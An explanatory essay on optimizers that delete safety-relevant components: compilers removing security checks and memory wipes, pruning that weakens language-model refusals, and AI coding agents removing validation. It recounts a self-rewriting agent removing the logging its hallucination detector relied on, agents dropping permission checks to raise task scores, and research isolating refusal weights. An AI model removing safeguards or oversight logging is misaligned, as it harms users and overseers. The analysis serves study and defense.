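# Optimizers that delete safety-relevant components because they look redundant

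## What it means for a part to look redundant and still be needed

Improving software and AI systems often means removing parts. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, drop steps that cannot change a result. Compression tools delete parts of a neural network so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and AI coding assistants cut lines that seem to do nothing. Most of these removals are harmless, and many are overdue. A few remove something meant to prevent a harm, and they are accepted because the measure of improvement didn't include that harm.

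Suppose a developer asks an AI coding assistant to simplify a web application. The assistant finds a function that checks user input before it reaches the database, assumes it is no longer needed, and deletes it. All the tests still pass, and the program behaves as before until someone enters the kind of input the function was there to block. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model asked to "simplify the code" deleted a validation function and two security scanners reported nothing new.

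The assistant in this story is an optimizer, which here means any process, automatic or model-driven, that changes a system to improve a stated measure such as speed, size or task score. The test run is its acceptance gate, the rule for deciding whether to keep a proposed change, usually by comparing scores before and after. The function was a safeguard, a part meant to prevent a harm. It was apparently redundant because removing it did not worsen the optimizer's measure on the cases the optimizer checked. It was also load-bearing because removing it broke a property people rely on, in at least some conditions that can occur.

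A part can look redundant and still be needed because redundancy depends on a measure, while need depends on a property, and the two may involve different sets of cases. Here S is the system and S − c is the same system without part c. The part is apparently redundant if S − c does no worse than S on the measure m over the checked cases C. It is needed, or load-bearing, if S has the property P and S − c lacks it in at least one of the cases D that can occur in use.

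A needed part can look redundant in two ways. The case where it matters may lie outside C, so nobody tries it. Or the case may lie inside C but m does not register P, as when a test runs the right input but does not check for the resulting failure. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises reviewers to treat passing tests as evidence about the behavior the tests examined, and not to assume without saying so that two programs are equivalent.

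### A guard that matters once in 10,000 inputs

The missing case is easy to put in numbers. Let a guard be needed on 1 input in 10,000, and let the optimizer try its change on 500 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. Each input has a 0.9999 chance of leaving the guard idle, so the chance that at least one of the 500 exercises it is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%. In roughly 95 trials out of 100 the deletion looks free. To have a 95% chance of exercising the guard even once, the optimizer would need about 30,000 inputs. A service that handles a million requests a day, meanwhile, needs the guard about a hundred times daily.

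For randomly drawn tests, 4.9% is the upper limit on the chance of noticing, because a test can run the guard without checking what it does. If only half of the tests that reach the guard would fail without it, the chance drops to about 2.5%. A good test suite can do better because its tests aren't random. A developer who knows what the guard is for can write a test that triggers it every time. The calculation therefore applies to optimizers that judge by sampling and to suites written without the guard in mind. Rerunning a fixed suite written that way doesn't help, because the same 500 inputs miss the same case on every run.

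*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) measures how often tests run a piece of code but still pass when it is changed. Its tool reverses a yes-or-no decision in a compiled program and reruns the tests that reach it. Across eleven open-source Java projects, 18% of the decision outcomes covered by tests could be changed without making any test fail. In one example, a method reports whether two intervals touch without overlapping, and a test checks that it returns "no" for two overlapping intervals. If one of the conditions for touching is forced to be true, the test still passes because a separate condition rules out overlap anyway. A second test, with two intervals well apart, fails when the same change is made, even though it takes only branches that the existing tests already took.

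In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues worked with whole methods, the larger, named blocks of code that make up a Java program. They emptied each method that the tests ran, reran the tests, and called the method pseudo-tested if no test failed. All 21 projects they examined contained pseudo-tested methods. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a median of 10.1% of methods being pseudo-tested across 19 open-source projects.

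Tests may miss safeguards more often than other code, since valid input seldom triggers them. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) took the 112 statements that a verification program uses to reject bad input and disabled them one at a time. In 75 cases, every test still passed. Hill measured only one codebase, which Hill also wrote, so the result doesn't give a typical rate, but it shows that the test suite for a program built to reject bad input can fail to check most of its rejections.

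These counts measure apparent redundancy, and some of it is real. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of their undetected changes and found that about a third did not change the program's results, while about half could have been detected only with a new input. The parts that can be removed or changed without failing a test therefore include some that are unnecessary and some whose function the tests don't check, and those test results can't be used to tell them apart.

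### Why a needed part can look redundant

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, often billions of them, which training adjusts. Safety training is further training that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic rather than in a line of code, so it is hard to locate and easy to disturb.

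An agent is a model that works toward a goal in steps, running commands, editing files and reading the results. Its harness consists of the prompts, rules, tools and code that turn the fixed model into an agent. A safeguard can therefore be in the model's weights, in the harness's written rules, or in ordinary software, and different optimizers work on each.

A needed part can look redundant to them for at least six reasons.

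- It does not affect the specified output. A line that wipes a password from memory after use is of this kind: nothing later reads the wiped memory, so the program prints the same answers without it. Vera-Pérez and colleagues give a plainer example, a list that raises a version number whenever someone adds an item. The test checks the length of the list and never the version number, so the step that raises it could vanish.
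- It scores low on the sample. Pruning deletes weights or larger units of a network to make it smaller or faster, and many pruning methods rank the weights by how much they matter on calibration data, a sample of text. If the sample consists of encyclopedia articles, weights that mainly serve refusals have little to do there.
- It is absent from the examples that another system copies. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. A student that learns from a hundred thousand solved equations never sees its teacher refuse anything. Strictly speaking nobody deletes the behavior in this case; it fails to arrive.
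- It is old, or off the current task. Agents that run for a long time replace their earlier history with a shorter summary, a step that practitioners call context compaction. A user's opening instruction to ask before deleting mail has no bearing on the spreadsheet that has occupied the agent for two hours, and a fair summary of the spreadsheet work can leave it out.
- It looks like clutter. A second check of a value that an earlier function already checked resembles careless duplication, and a handler for an error that has never occurred resembles nervousness. Tidying goes largely by looks.
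- Another part covers for it. If two safeguards each block the same harm, removing one produces no harm to observe. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, call this a masked deletion.

A safeguard can look redundant for several reasons at once. For example, a duplicate check for a rare input looks like clutter, never triggers on the sample, and sits behind another check.

Parts that lower the task score should be classed separately. For example, an agent with a limited number of steps finishes more tasks if it stops asking file owners for permission. The rule that makes it ask is technically apparently redundant, since deleting it does not worsen the task score. But deleting it raises the score, so the optimizer's approval of the change doesn't depend on luck or a small sample. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, removed the logging that its detector of hallucinations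 (invented results) relied on, as So and colleagues recount.

Adding test cases makes it more likely that the tests will include a rare situation in which a guard is needed. But it doesn't help protect a safeguard that lowers the score and whose benefit the score doesn't measure. In that case, more tests make it easier to confirm that deleting the safeguard raises the score.

### Two hard examples

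In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock. The algorithm kept a population of fifty candidate designs, each a configuration for a 10-by-10 corner of a reprogrammable chip. It favored the better designs as parents, then recombined and mutated them. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports that the final circuit did the task with no fault visible on an oscilloscope.

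Thompson then used two methods to find which cells the circuit could do without. The first was to trace the wiring diagram, which showed that only about half of the cells and wires were on a path to the output. The second was ablation, which means removing or disabling a part on purpose to see what changes. A program picked a cell at random, froze its output at a constant value, measured the circuit again, and left the cell frozen if performance held. Thompson put the working core at 32 cells. But freezing some cells that the diagram had ruled out made the circuit perform worse. One of them had an output connected to nothing, and freezing it degraded performance severely. Thompson could only conjecture how such cells affected the circuit, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling with their neighbors.

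The definition handles this case well enough. The cells looked redundant in the diagram, but the circuit needed them for its task. The weak point was the diagram, which was a theory of what can influence what. An optimizer that relied on it to choose deletions would have broken the circuit, while one that measured the effect of each deletion would have kept the cell whose loss did severe damage.

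Thompson also found some cells in the top-left corner that had so little effect that freezing any one of them passed the automatic check, even though he had made the measurements longer than those used during evolution. Freezing all of them together caused a quite noticeable loss in performance. Thompson had to check by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time for stray pulses. When a check tests one deletion at a time and its measurements are noisy, every deletion can pass even though all of them together would have failed. The definition therefore has to apply to sets of parts as well as to single ones.

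Truly dead code, by contrast, does nothing in any of the cases in D, the set of cases that can occur, so it is redundant on any measure and removing it is right. If it stays, everyone who reads the program must work out that it does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes restructuring tasks in which the agent must remove obsolete definitions, helpers and imports, and it compares test results from before and after the change. In one task from *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), the agent is told to delete a script that nothing refers to any longer, without a transition period.

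That script is named `release.py`, which suggests how little code is certain to be dead. People often run release scripts by hand, and a search of the code for references would not reveal that. In the task, the user's instruction settles whether the script is dead. Without it, the absence of references would show only that the script is unused in the cases the search covers. The usual rule of caution is Chesterton's fence, from a passage in G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929): anyone who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out its use before asking to clear it away.

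### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

People also remove safeguards on purpose. Someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model, or disables a permission check to get into a system, targets the part because it is a safeguard. When an optimizer deletes a safeguard by accident, the part's protective function plays no role in the choice, and the optimizer would also have deleted a useless part with the same score. Deleting a safeguard because it lowers the score falls between these two cases, because nobody intends harm but the optimizer still removes the safeguard because of what it does.

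When researchers locate a model's refusal behavior and cut it out, they prove that a small, well-aimed change can remove it. To learn whether routine compression also removes it, they have to measure the effects of routine compression itself.

It also affects the odds after a loss. The 4.9% and the hundred requests a day above are both based on inputs drawn at random, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A check that ordinary traffic needs once in 10,000 requests may be needed on every request from an attacker who knows it is gone.

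## Compilers: correct optimizations that remove security checks

Compilers are unusually strict optimizers because each deletion must be correct for every input the language allows, not just for the behavior a test suite samples. Researchers have proved that several common optimizations meet this requirement. Compilers still delete safeguards because they have to preserve only the behavior that the language standard defines as observable, and only in runs without undefined behavior.

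For any given input, a compiled program must produce the results its source code describes, but the compiler may reorder, merge or drop the steps in between. The C standard describes an idealized machine with variables, a call stack and stored data. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) points out that this description leaves out stack usage, running time and power consumption, among other properties of the physical computer. The standard also leaves some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer, which refers to no object. If a run performs an undefined operation, the standard requires nothing of the result, so the compiler may optimize as if that run could never happen.

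In the earlier definition, m is whether the output stays the same, and C is all runs free of undefined operations. Removing the password wipe doesn't change the output, so m doesn't detect the removal. An arithmetic overflow check matters only in runs that the standard excludes from C. More testing against the same standard would save neither the wipe nor the overflow check, because the compiler's justification already covers every case in C.

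### Three deletions

The first example reads a password, computes a hash (a scrambled fingerprint of it) and wipes the original.

```c
char pwd[64];
read_password(pwd);
hash = compute_hash(pwd);
memset(pwd, 0, sizeof(pwd));   /* wipe */
return hash;
```

The `memset` call fills the 64 bytes with zeros. Since `pwd` is a local variable, it stops existing when the function returns, and nothing reads it between the wipe and the return. This makes the wipe a dead store, meaning a write that nothing reads, so the compiler removes it in an optimization called dead store elimination. The function returns the same hash slightly sooner, but the password stays in memory until something overwrites it. An attacker can recover it from a crash dump or through a memory error elsewhere in the program. Wiping the array with a loop doesn't help, because those writes are dead stores too.

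The second example comes from a Linux driver for virtual network devices.

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;   /* reads through tun */
if (!tun)                    /* is tun null? */
    return POLLERR;
```

Red Hat, the Linux vendor, traces the first line to a patch meant to stop hostile programs from tying up kernel memory. The line dereferences `tun` before the code tests whether `tun` is null. Dereferencing a null pointer is undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume `tun` isn't null, which makes the test always false. GCC, the GNU compiler, therefore deletes the test.

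In most programs this does little harm, because reading through a null pointer crashes the program at once. In the kernel, however, a local user could arrange for address zero to hold real memory. The read then succeeded, and without the test the function went on to use data the attacker had supplied. Ubuntu's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009) lists kernels 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as vulnerable and reports that local users could gain privileges. Two weeks before that entry appeared, kernel developers were discussing the same bug as a crash, in a thread that includes a message from Miller (2009).

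The third example tries to detect overflow.

```c
if (x + 10 < x)
    reject();
```

A 32-bit signed integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If `x` is 2,147,483,640, adding 10 on ordinary hardware wraps around to −2,147,483,646, and the test catches it. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler can assume it never happens. Under that assumption, `x + 10` is always larger than `x` and the test is always false, so the compiler removes it.

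The programmer can fix the last two examples by testing before doing the risky operation. For the overflow, the test compares `x` with the largest integer minus 10. For the driver, Lawall (2009) proposed a patch that moves the read below the null test. Moving the password wipe wouldn't help, because it is already in the right place.

### Why a proof of correctness misses them

D'Silva and colleagues use the term "correctness-security gap" for cases where an optimization preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in the source code. They explain it as a game between a compiler writer and a security analyst. The players first decide what an attacker can observe. The analyst then picks a run of the compiled program, and the writer must find a run of the original that gives the attacker the same observations. The optimization is correct with respect to that attacker if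 the writer can always find a matching run, including when the two programs are swapped.

If the attacker sees only the values that functions receive and return, the writer wins the password example, because both versions return the same hash. If the attacker can also see memory left on the stack, the analyst can pick a run that ends with the password still there. The writer can't match it, because every run of the original ends with zeros in that place. The two games differ only in what the attacker can see. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the existing proof techniques are adequate but that the machine model behind the proofs leaves out too much.

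The gap also includes changes that delete nothing. A program might load a secret only after checking the user's privileges. To make the common path faster, a compiler can load the secret first and zero it if the check fails. Or a programmer may give two branches equal work so that timing doesn't reveal which one ran, but the compiler may simplify one of them.

Compiler developers reply that programmers never stated the property in the source code. D'Silva and colleagues cite a GCC developer who emphasized that GCC 3.2 was meant to preserve only the meaning of C as the ISO standard defines it. The null-pointer dispute had begun years before the driver bug. In a 2005 thread titled "Not a GCC bug", Jakub Jelinek cited the standard's rule that a null pointer never equals a pointer to an object. Moffett (2005) answered that a system that lets programs place memory at address zero needs a compiler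 that can handle it. Some outsiders defended the compiler's behavior. In *A zero pointer is not a null pointer*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, nix (2009) called an attacker's control of low addresses a problem unique to kernels.

The reply is strong for the null and overflow tests, which programmers can write correctly in C. It is weaker for the password, because the idealized machine has no leftover memory, so a programmer can't use an ordinary assignment or `memset` to require that such memory be cleared. D'Silva and colleagues themselves don't call compilers buggy for failing a criterion that nobody designed them to meet.

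The reply also depends on programmers knowing the rules, and C has more than 200 about undefined behavior. For *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), Xu, Lu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years of C programming. About 90% knew what undefined behavior was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never occurs, and 42% knew that this assumption can create security bugs. Respondents rated responsibility on a scale from 1 (the programmer's) to 9 (the compiler's), and the average was just under 6, slightly toward the compiler.

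### How many such bugs researchers have found

Xu and colleagues also searched for real cases, starting with 10,777 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, the toolkit behind the Clang compiler, and nearly a million Linux kernel commit messages. Filtering by report fields and keywords left 4,827, which took about 1,500 person-hours to analyze. They counted a case only if the unoptimized program did not have the security problem, optimization created it, and the compiler followed the language's rules.

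They found 122 bugs of 48 types. In 60 of them, the compiler removed security-related code because it assumed, for example, that the program had no undefined behavior. Another 21 exposed sensitive data, in some cases because the compiler deleted the code that wiped it, so deletions probably make up more than half of the total. The compiler introduced insecure instructions in 25 cases, reordered code in 10, broke timing guarantees in five, and created a leak through the processor's speculative execution in one.

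In one of the reordering bugs, the check stayed in the compiled program but didn't work. A database program tested for a zero divisor and, if it found one, called an error function that never returns. GCC assumed that the function would return, so it treated the division after the call as certain to run. On one type of processor, it moved the division ahead of the test, and the program crashed when the divisor was zero.

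These counts don't measure how often compilers remove safeguards, because the search covered only the bug trackers of two compilers and the history of one kernel, and deletions that nobody notices don't get reported.

*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) provides 429 short C programs, taken from GCC and LLVM bug reports, for testing detection tools. Of these, 280 show a security bug that the compiler introduced, and 149 are difficult cases that don't qualify. In 86 of the 149, the compiler's change was equivalent or benign. A tool that flags every deleted operation would do badly on these cases, so the collection tests whether tools can distinguish security-relevant code from dead code.

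People also find the distinction hard. Two reviewers with compiler coursework, working from the code and the bug reports, disagreed on 60 of the 429 programs, and a third person settled those. The 280 can't be compared with the 122 in the earlier study, because Pradhan and colleagues also include cases in which the compiler itself made an error. In one case, a programmer set Clang to add bounds checks, but it left one out when the code accessed the same array element through a slightly different expression.

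### Marks that tell a compiler to keep a step

A programmer who needs a step that looks redundant has to mark it, both for compilers and for AI agents that edit the code. The oldest mark in C is the keyword `volatile`, which requires the compiler to preserve each access to a variable and can therefore keep it from deleting code that wipes memory. D'Silva and colleagues object that developers often misunderstand `volatile`, that compilers have implemented it incorrectly, and that it doesn't address many of the other optimizations they list.

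Compiler flags work on a whole file or program. The flag `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` makes GCC keep tests like the one in the network driver, and the Linux kernel now uses it. Sabin (2009) quoted Brad Spengler's complaint that the flag's absence deserved its own vulnerability entry, since the driver wasn't the only problem. Sabin also asked why GCC had no warning for null tests that it treated as useless.

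Xu and colleagues tested such settings on the 34 bug types they could reproduce. They counted a setting as effective if it prevented the bug or caught it at compile time or run time.

| Setting | Compiler | Bugs prevented or caught | Performance overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimization | GCC | 9.7% | baseline |
| Full optimization | Clang | 16.0% | baseline |
| Selected optimizations restricted | GCC | 61.3% | 23.8% |
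| Selected optimizations restricted | Clang | 48.0% | 8.1% |
| No optimization | GCC | 67.7% | 211.4% |
| No optimization | Clang | 80.0% | 170.0% |

Restricting selected optimizations gives GCC most of the protection of switching optimization off, at about a ninth of the cost. Neither setting prevents everything.

Explicit-erase functions are a narrower fix. Microsoft's libraries have `SecureZeroMemory`, and the Linux kernel has `memzero_explicit`, which calls `memset` and then uses a safeguard to stop the compiler from discarding the call. Kernel developers have had to change that safeguard twice. One change installed a memory barrier, an empty piece of assembly code that is declared as code that may access any memory. GCC must assume the assembly might read the buffer, so it doesn't remove the zeroing.

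LLVM removed the `memset` anyway. According to Daniel Borkmann's commit to the Linux kernel's *lib* code, the program never gave the buffer's address to anything outside the function, so LLVM could keep the whole buffer in processor registers. Assembly code that accesses only memory could not read the buffer there, so LLVM could again treat the zeros as unused. The barrier had worked because of how one compiler behaved, and no written rule required other compilers to do the same. Borkmann's fix passes the buffer's address to the empty assembly code as an input, so the compiler must assume that the code reads the contents. With the fix, GCC and Clang both kept the `memset` in his test program. LLVM's developers had treated a similar report as not a bug, and Borkmann described the danger to the existing kernel as largely theoretical.

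In *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations*, Vu, Cohen and colleagues (2021) tried to turn this trick into a rule by adding operations to LLVM that observe a value without revealing to the optimizer how they use it. After a wipe, the programmer inserts an observation of the buffer and passes its result to an artificial output. The compiler must preserve outputs, so it must also preserve the observation and the zeros being observed. It removes the artificial operations when it writes the final machine code.

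Their method also protects safeguards that rely on deliberate duplication. Software for smart cards may keep two copies of a loop counter and compare them to detect an attacker who physically disturbs the chip. The copies always agree on a chip that works properly, so an ordinary compiler deletes the comparison. Their method hides the second copy's value from the optimizer, so the compiler keeps the comparison.

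In tests at six optimization levels, all 616 observations survived. The protected security programs ran between 1.2 and 12.6 times as fast as unoptimized versions. The method assumes programs have no undefined behavior, so it doesn't protect the null and overflow tests as originally written. It also can't prevent a compiler from adding new branches, and one function meant to run in constant time had to be rewritten. In Vu and colleagues' comparison, empty assembly code gave mostly the same results, but they warn that future compilers are free to analyze it.

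*Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) proposes checking the result of each compilation instead. The programmer must state a security property, the compiler produces evidence that its changes preserve it, and a separate checker examines the evidence. Every violation in the compiled program must match one in the source with the same cause. Requiring only that secure programs stay secure would be too weak. A program that already leaks whether a key is valid isn't secure, so a compiler could delete the wipe, expose the whole key and still meet that requirement.

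### Deleting only checks that cannot fail

Some safeguards protect a property that is already expressed in the code. Languages such as Swift, Rust and Julia insert a check before each array access and stop the program if the position lies outside the array. These checks can slow a program down. Julia's standard matrix multiplication runs about four times as fast without them. Programmers who want the speed usually switch the checks off for a whole loop or program.

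*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) presents ODeSSy, a tool that removes checks one at a time, and only with a proof. ODeSSy translates the code leading up to a check into logical conditions and adds the condition that the check fails. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to test whether all of them can hold together. If the solver proves that they can't, the check can never fail, so ODeSSy deletes it. If the solver finds a possible failure or runs out of time, the check stays.

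A data-compression program in Julia shows the difference from the overflow example. Its loop reads position `i + len` of an array only while `i + len` is at most `n`, the array's length. The bounds check is still needed, although it looks like a duplicate of that condition. Julia's integers wrap around, and for an `n` close to 2⁶³ the solver found a case in which `i + len` becomes a large negative number. That number passes the loop's condition but points outside the array.

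No existing computer could hold an array that long. ODeSSy therefore creates two copies of the loop, the original and one without the checks. Before the loop starts, the program tests once whether `n` lies between 0 and 2⁶². If it does, the program runs the copy without the checks, and otherwise it runs the original. Julia compiles programs as they run, so the researchers applied the change by hand. It made the program four times as fast.

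The proofs assume, among other things, that values read from memory are well defined. The method works only on safeguards with a condition that can fail, so it doesn't apply to a password wipe. Across 17 benchmark programs, ODeSSy removed between 4% and 100% of the checks that had survived ordinary optimization. Seven programs became more than 10% faster, and four became slower. In a quicker mode with a much shorter time limit, the solver completed 382 of the 885 proofs it had found in the thorough mode, and checks without a completed proof stayed in the programs.

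## Pruning: refusal behavior lost with low-scoring weights

Pruning tools rank a neural network's weights by a score and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Unlike a compiler, they don't prove that a deletion is correct. The score is usually computed from ordinary text, and developers usually judge the smaller model by its accuracy on general benchmarks, so the model can lose refusal behavior without either measure detecting it.

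### How a weight gets its score

Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products to form each output. Magnitude pruning, the simplest pruning method, removes the weights closest to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the flaw in this method with an output that has two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Magnitude pruning removes the weight closer to zero, even if its input is so much larger that removing it changes y more than removing the other weight would.

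Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by

|weight| × size of its input on calibration data

The size of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in the sample. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. At 50% sparsity, half the weights feeding each output are zero. Sun and colleagues calibrated on 128 passages from C4, a collection of web text. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes that sample, at 2,048 tokens per passage, as the default for existing methods.

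Wanda preserves accuracy well. The 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 averaged 67.08% on seven tasks before pruning and 67.03% after Wanda removed half its weights. The 7-billion-weight version fell from 59.71% to 56.24% with Wanda and to 51.14% with magnitude pruning.

Now suppose that one of two weights feeding an output responds mainly to harmful requests.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
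| Size of the weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Typical input on harmless text | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Wanda score | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Input on a harmful prompt | 5 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to the output on that prompt | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Wanda removes weight A because A appears redundant on harmless text, which makes up nearly all of the calibration sample. But A is four times as large as the weight Wanda keeps, and on harmful prompts it contributes twenty times as much. Magnitude pruning would have kept A because of its size.

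Adding a little harmful text to the sample would reverse the ranking, because the score squares the inputs before adding them, so rare large values count heavily. In this example, A overtakes B once about 0.2% of the tokens (roughly 550 of the 262,144 in the default sample) come from harmful prompts. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* tries a similar remedy for truthfulness, mixing C4 with data from a truthfulness benchmark.

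An accuracy check after pruning can also miss the loss, as Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found for image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly more or less than the average did. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy was still 72.60%, but the number of such classes rose to 637. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

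With 1,000 equal classes, a network could completely lose the ability to recognize one of them and its accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. General benchmarks for language models contain few or no harmful requests, so a complete loss of refusal might lower scores by even less. However, some of what Hooker and colleagues' networks lost mattered little. People who examined the images judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of those that pruned and unpruned networks classified differently, compared with 9% of the others.

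### The argument that refusal goes first

Many researchers expect pruning to do more than endanger refusal. They expect it to remove refusal before other abilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give the argument in a form that comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Refusal depends on a small number of specialized weights.
2. Those weights score low on ordinary text, because safety is a tiny part of what the model learned.
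3. Pruning therefore breaks refusal while leaving the model fluent.

Huang and colleagues argue this without testing it on pruned models; their experiments compare quantized ones. The second premise can hold for a single weight, as with weight A, but we would need experiments to find out whether it holds for the weights that real models use to refuse.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) still treats the first premise as established, and cites *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) among its evidence. Wei and colleagues scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on harmless instructions paired with answers. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. When they removed these weights, less than 3% of the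 total, the smaller model went from refusing every harmful request to failing to refuse over 90% of them. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, used a different method to find critical components and got a different result. They ran LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes images as well as text, on pairs of harmful and harmless inputs. They then copied internal values from the harmless run into the harmful one, one component at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model between words of refusal and words of compliance. When they pruned the 30 components with the largest effect to 50% sparsity, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 39.0% to 32.5%. This was close to the 32.6% average over ten trials in which they pruned random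 sets of the same size.

The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. Wei and colleagues selected individual weights and deleted all of them. Elluru and colleagues studied whole attention or processing layers, plus the projector that connects the image encoder to the language model, and Wanda removed only the lower-scoring half of the weights in each. If a few vital weights sit in those layers and score high, Wanda would have kept them. The later study therefore shows, for one model, that routine pruning does no special damage to refusal when applied to the layers that seem to matter most for it, but it doesn't refute the claim that refusal depends on few weights.

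### Whether those weights score low

The second premise has weaker support, and some of the evidence against it comes from Wei and colleagues. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, without subtracting any from that set, the model lost its safety completely, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks also fell to about 0.35, below the 0.375 or so expected from guessing. The weights that matter most for refusal therefore matter for ordinary language too, and a pruning tool calibrated on ordinary text would tend to keep them.

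The 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues isolated rank lower on harmless text only because the researchers selected them that way. In the settings that worked best, they subtracted roughly the top 5% of weights for ordinary answers, so an isolated weight could rank anywhere in the other 95%. Pruning to 50% sparsity removes only the bottom half. Establishing the premise would require counting how many refusal weights fall below that cut when Wanda scores them on web text, which the experiment wasn't designed to do.

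### Lost refusals and broken sentences

A pruned model can stop refusing harmful requests because it answers them or because it no longer writes coherent sentences. Only the first failure gives a user harmful instructions. To tell these apart, Elluru and colleagues pruned their model at four levels and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge its replies to harmful inputs from a 420-item test set.

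| Sparsity | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Coherent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

By 30% sparsity, refusals had fallen by 7.3 points, and harmful answers had replaced about half of the lost refusals. Between 30% and 50%, the model changed sharply, mostly because incoherent output rose almost sixfold. Harmful answers fell below their original level. The model was already weak at refusing before pruning. It wasn't tested between 30% and 50%, so the figures don't show more precisely where the sharp change occurred.

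Whether the 50% model appears safer than the original can depend on the test. If only harmful answers count as failures, it would appear safer, with a failure rate of 56.1% against 61.0%. Wei and colleagues instead counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases. By that test, the 50% model's failure rate would be 78.1% if none of its incoherent replies contained such a phrase.

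Elluru and colleagues attribute the damage to Wanda preserving each layer's output separately, without protecting the computation as a whole. Their analysis also assumes that the inputs to a layer vary independently. Under that assumption, the expected squared error from a set of deletions is the sum of the squared scores, so removing the lowest-scoring weights is the best choice. Suppose a layer loses ten weights that each contributed 0.1 to an output. The typical error is about 0.32 if the contributions vary independently around zero, but the error is 1.0 if some kind of prompt pushes all ten in the same direction. Similarly, each cell in the corner of Thompson's evolved circuit could be frozen without harm, but freezing them together impaired the circuit.

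Other researchers have also found that damage from pruning appears suddenly. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) used several methods to prune four models that control household devices, then retrained them. The dense models, which use all their weights for every token, tolerated a narrow range of pruning and then deteriorated sharply.

### Removing whole blocks

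A language model passes text through a stack of similar blocks, each containing several layers, and depth pruning deletes some of these blocks. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Dhoka and colleagues scored each block by how much its output differed from its input, so a block that barely changed its input looked redundant. They removed two of 16 blocks from Llama-3.2-1B and from OLMo-2-1B, seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B.

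Before pruning, the models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts. Afterward they refused between 29% and 51%.

Calibration on harmless text can't fully explain this loss. The scoring sample had 126 examples in six equal groups, one of which came from a pool of both harmful and harmless requests. Refusal fell in all four models even though the scores were based partly on harmful requests.

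The study also contradicts the argument's conclusion about the order in which abilities are lost. Scores for correct function calls, which an agent needs to use tools, fell to 0–5% of their original level, and mathematics scores fell to 0–7%. Safety scores, corrected for chance, fell only to 29–64%. On average across the four models, safety was the second least damaged of six abilities, after instruction following. The models lost refusals, but by then they could hardly do arithmetic, so any reasonable acceptance gate would have rejected them.

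The safety score behind this ranking combines the share of unsafe prompts that a model refuses with the share of harmless prompts that it answers, so even a model that never refuses scores 50%. Without the correction for this baseline, safety seemed to keep 75% to 85% of its value.

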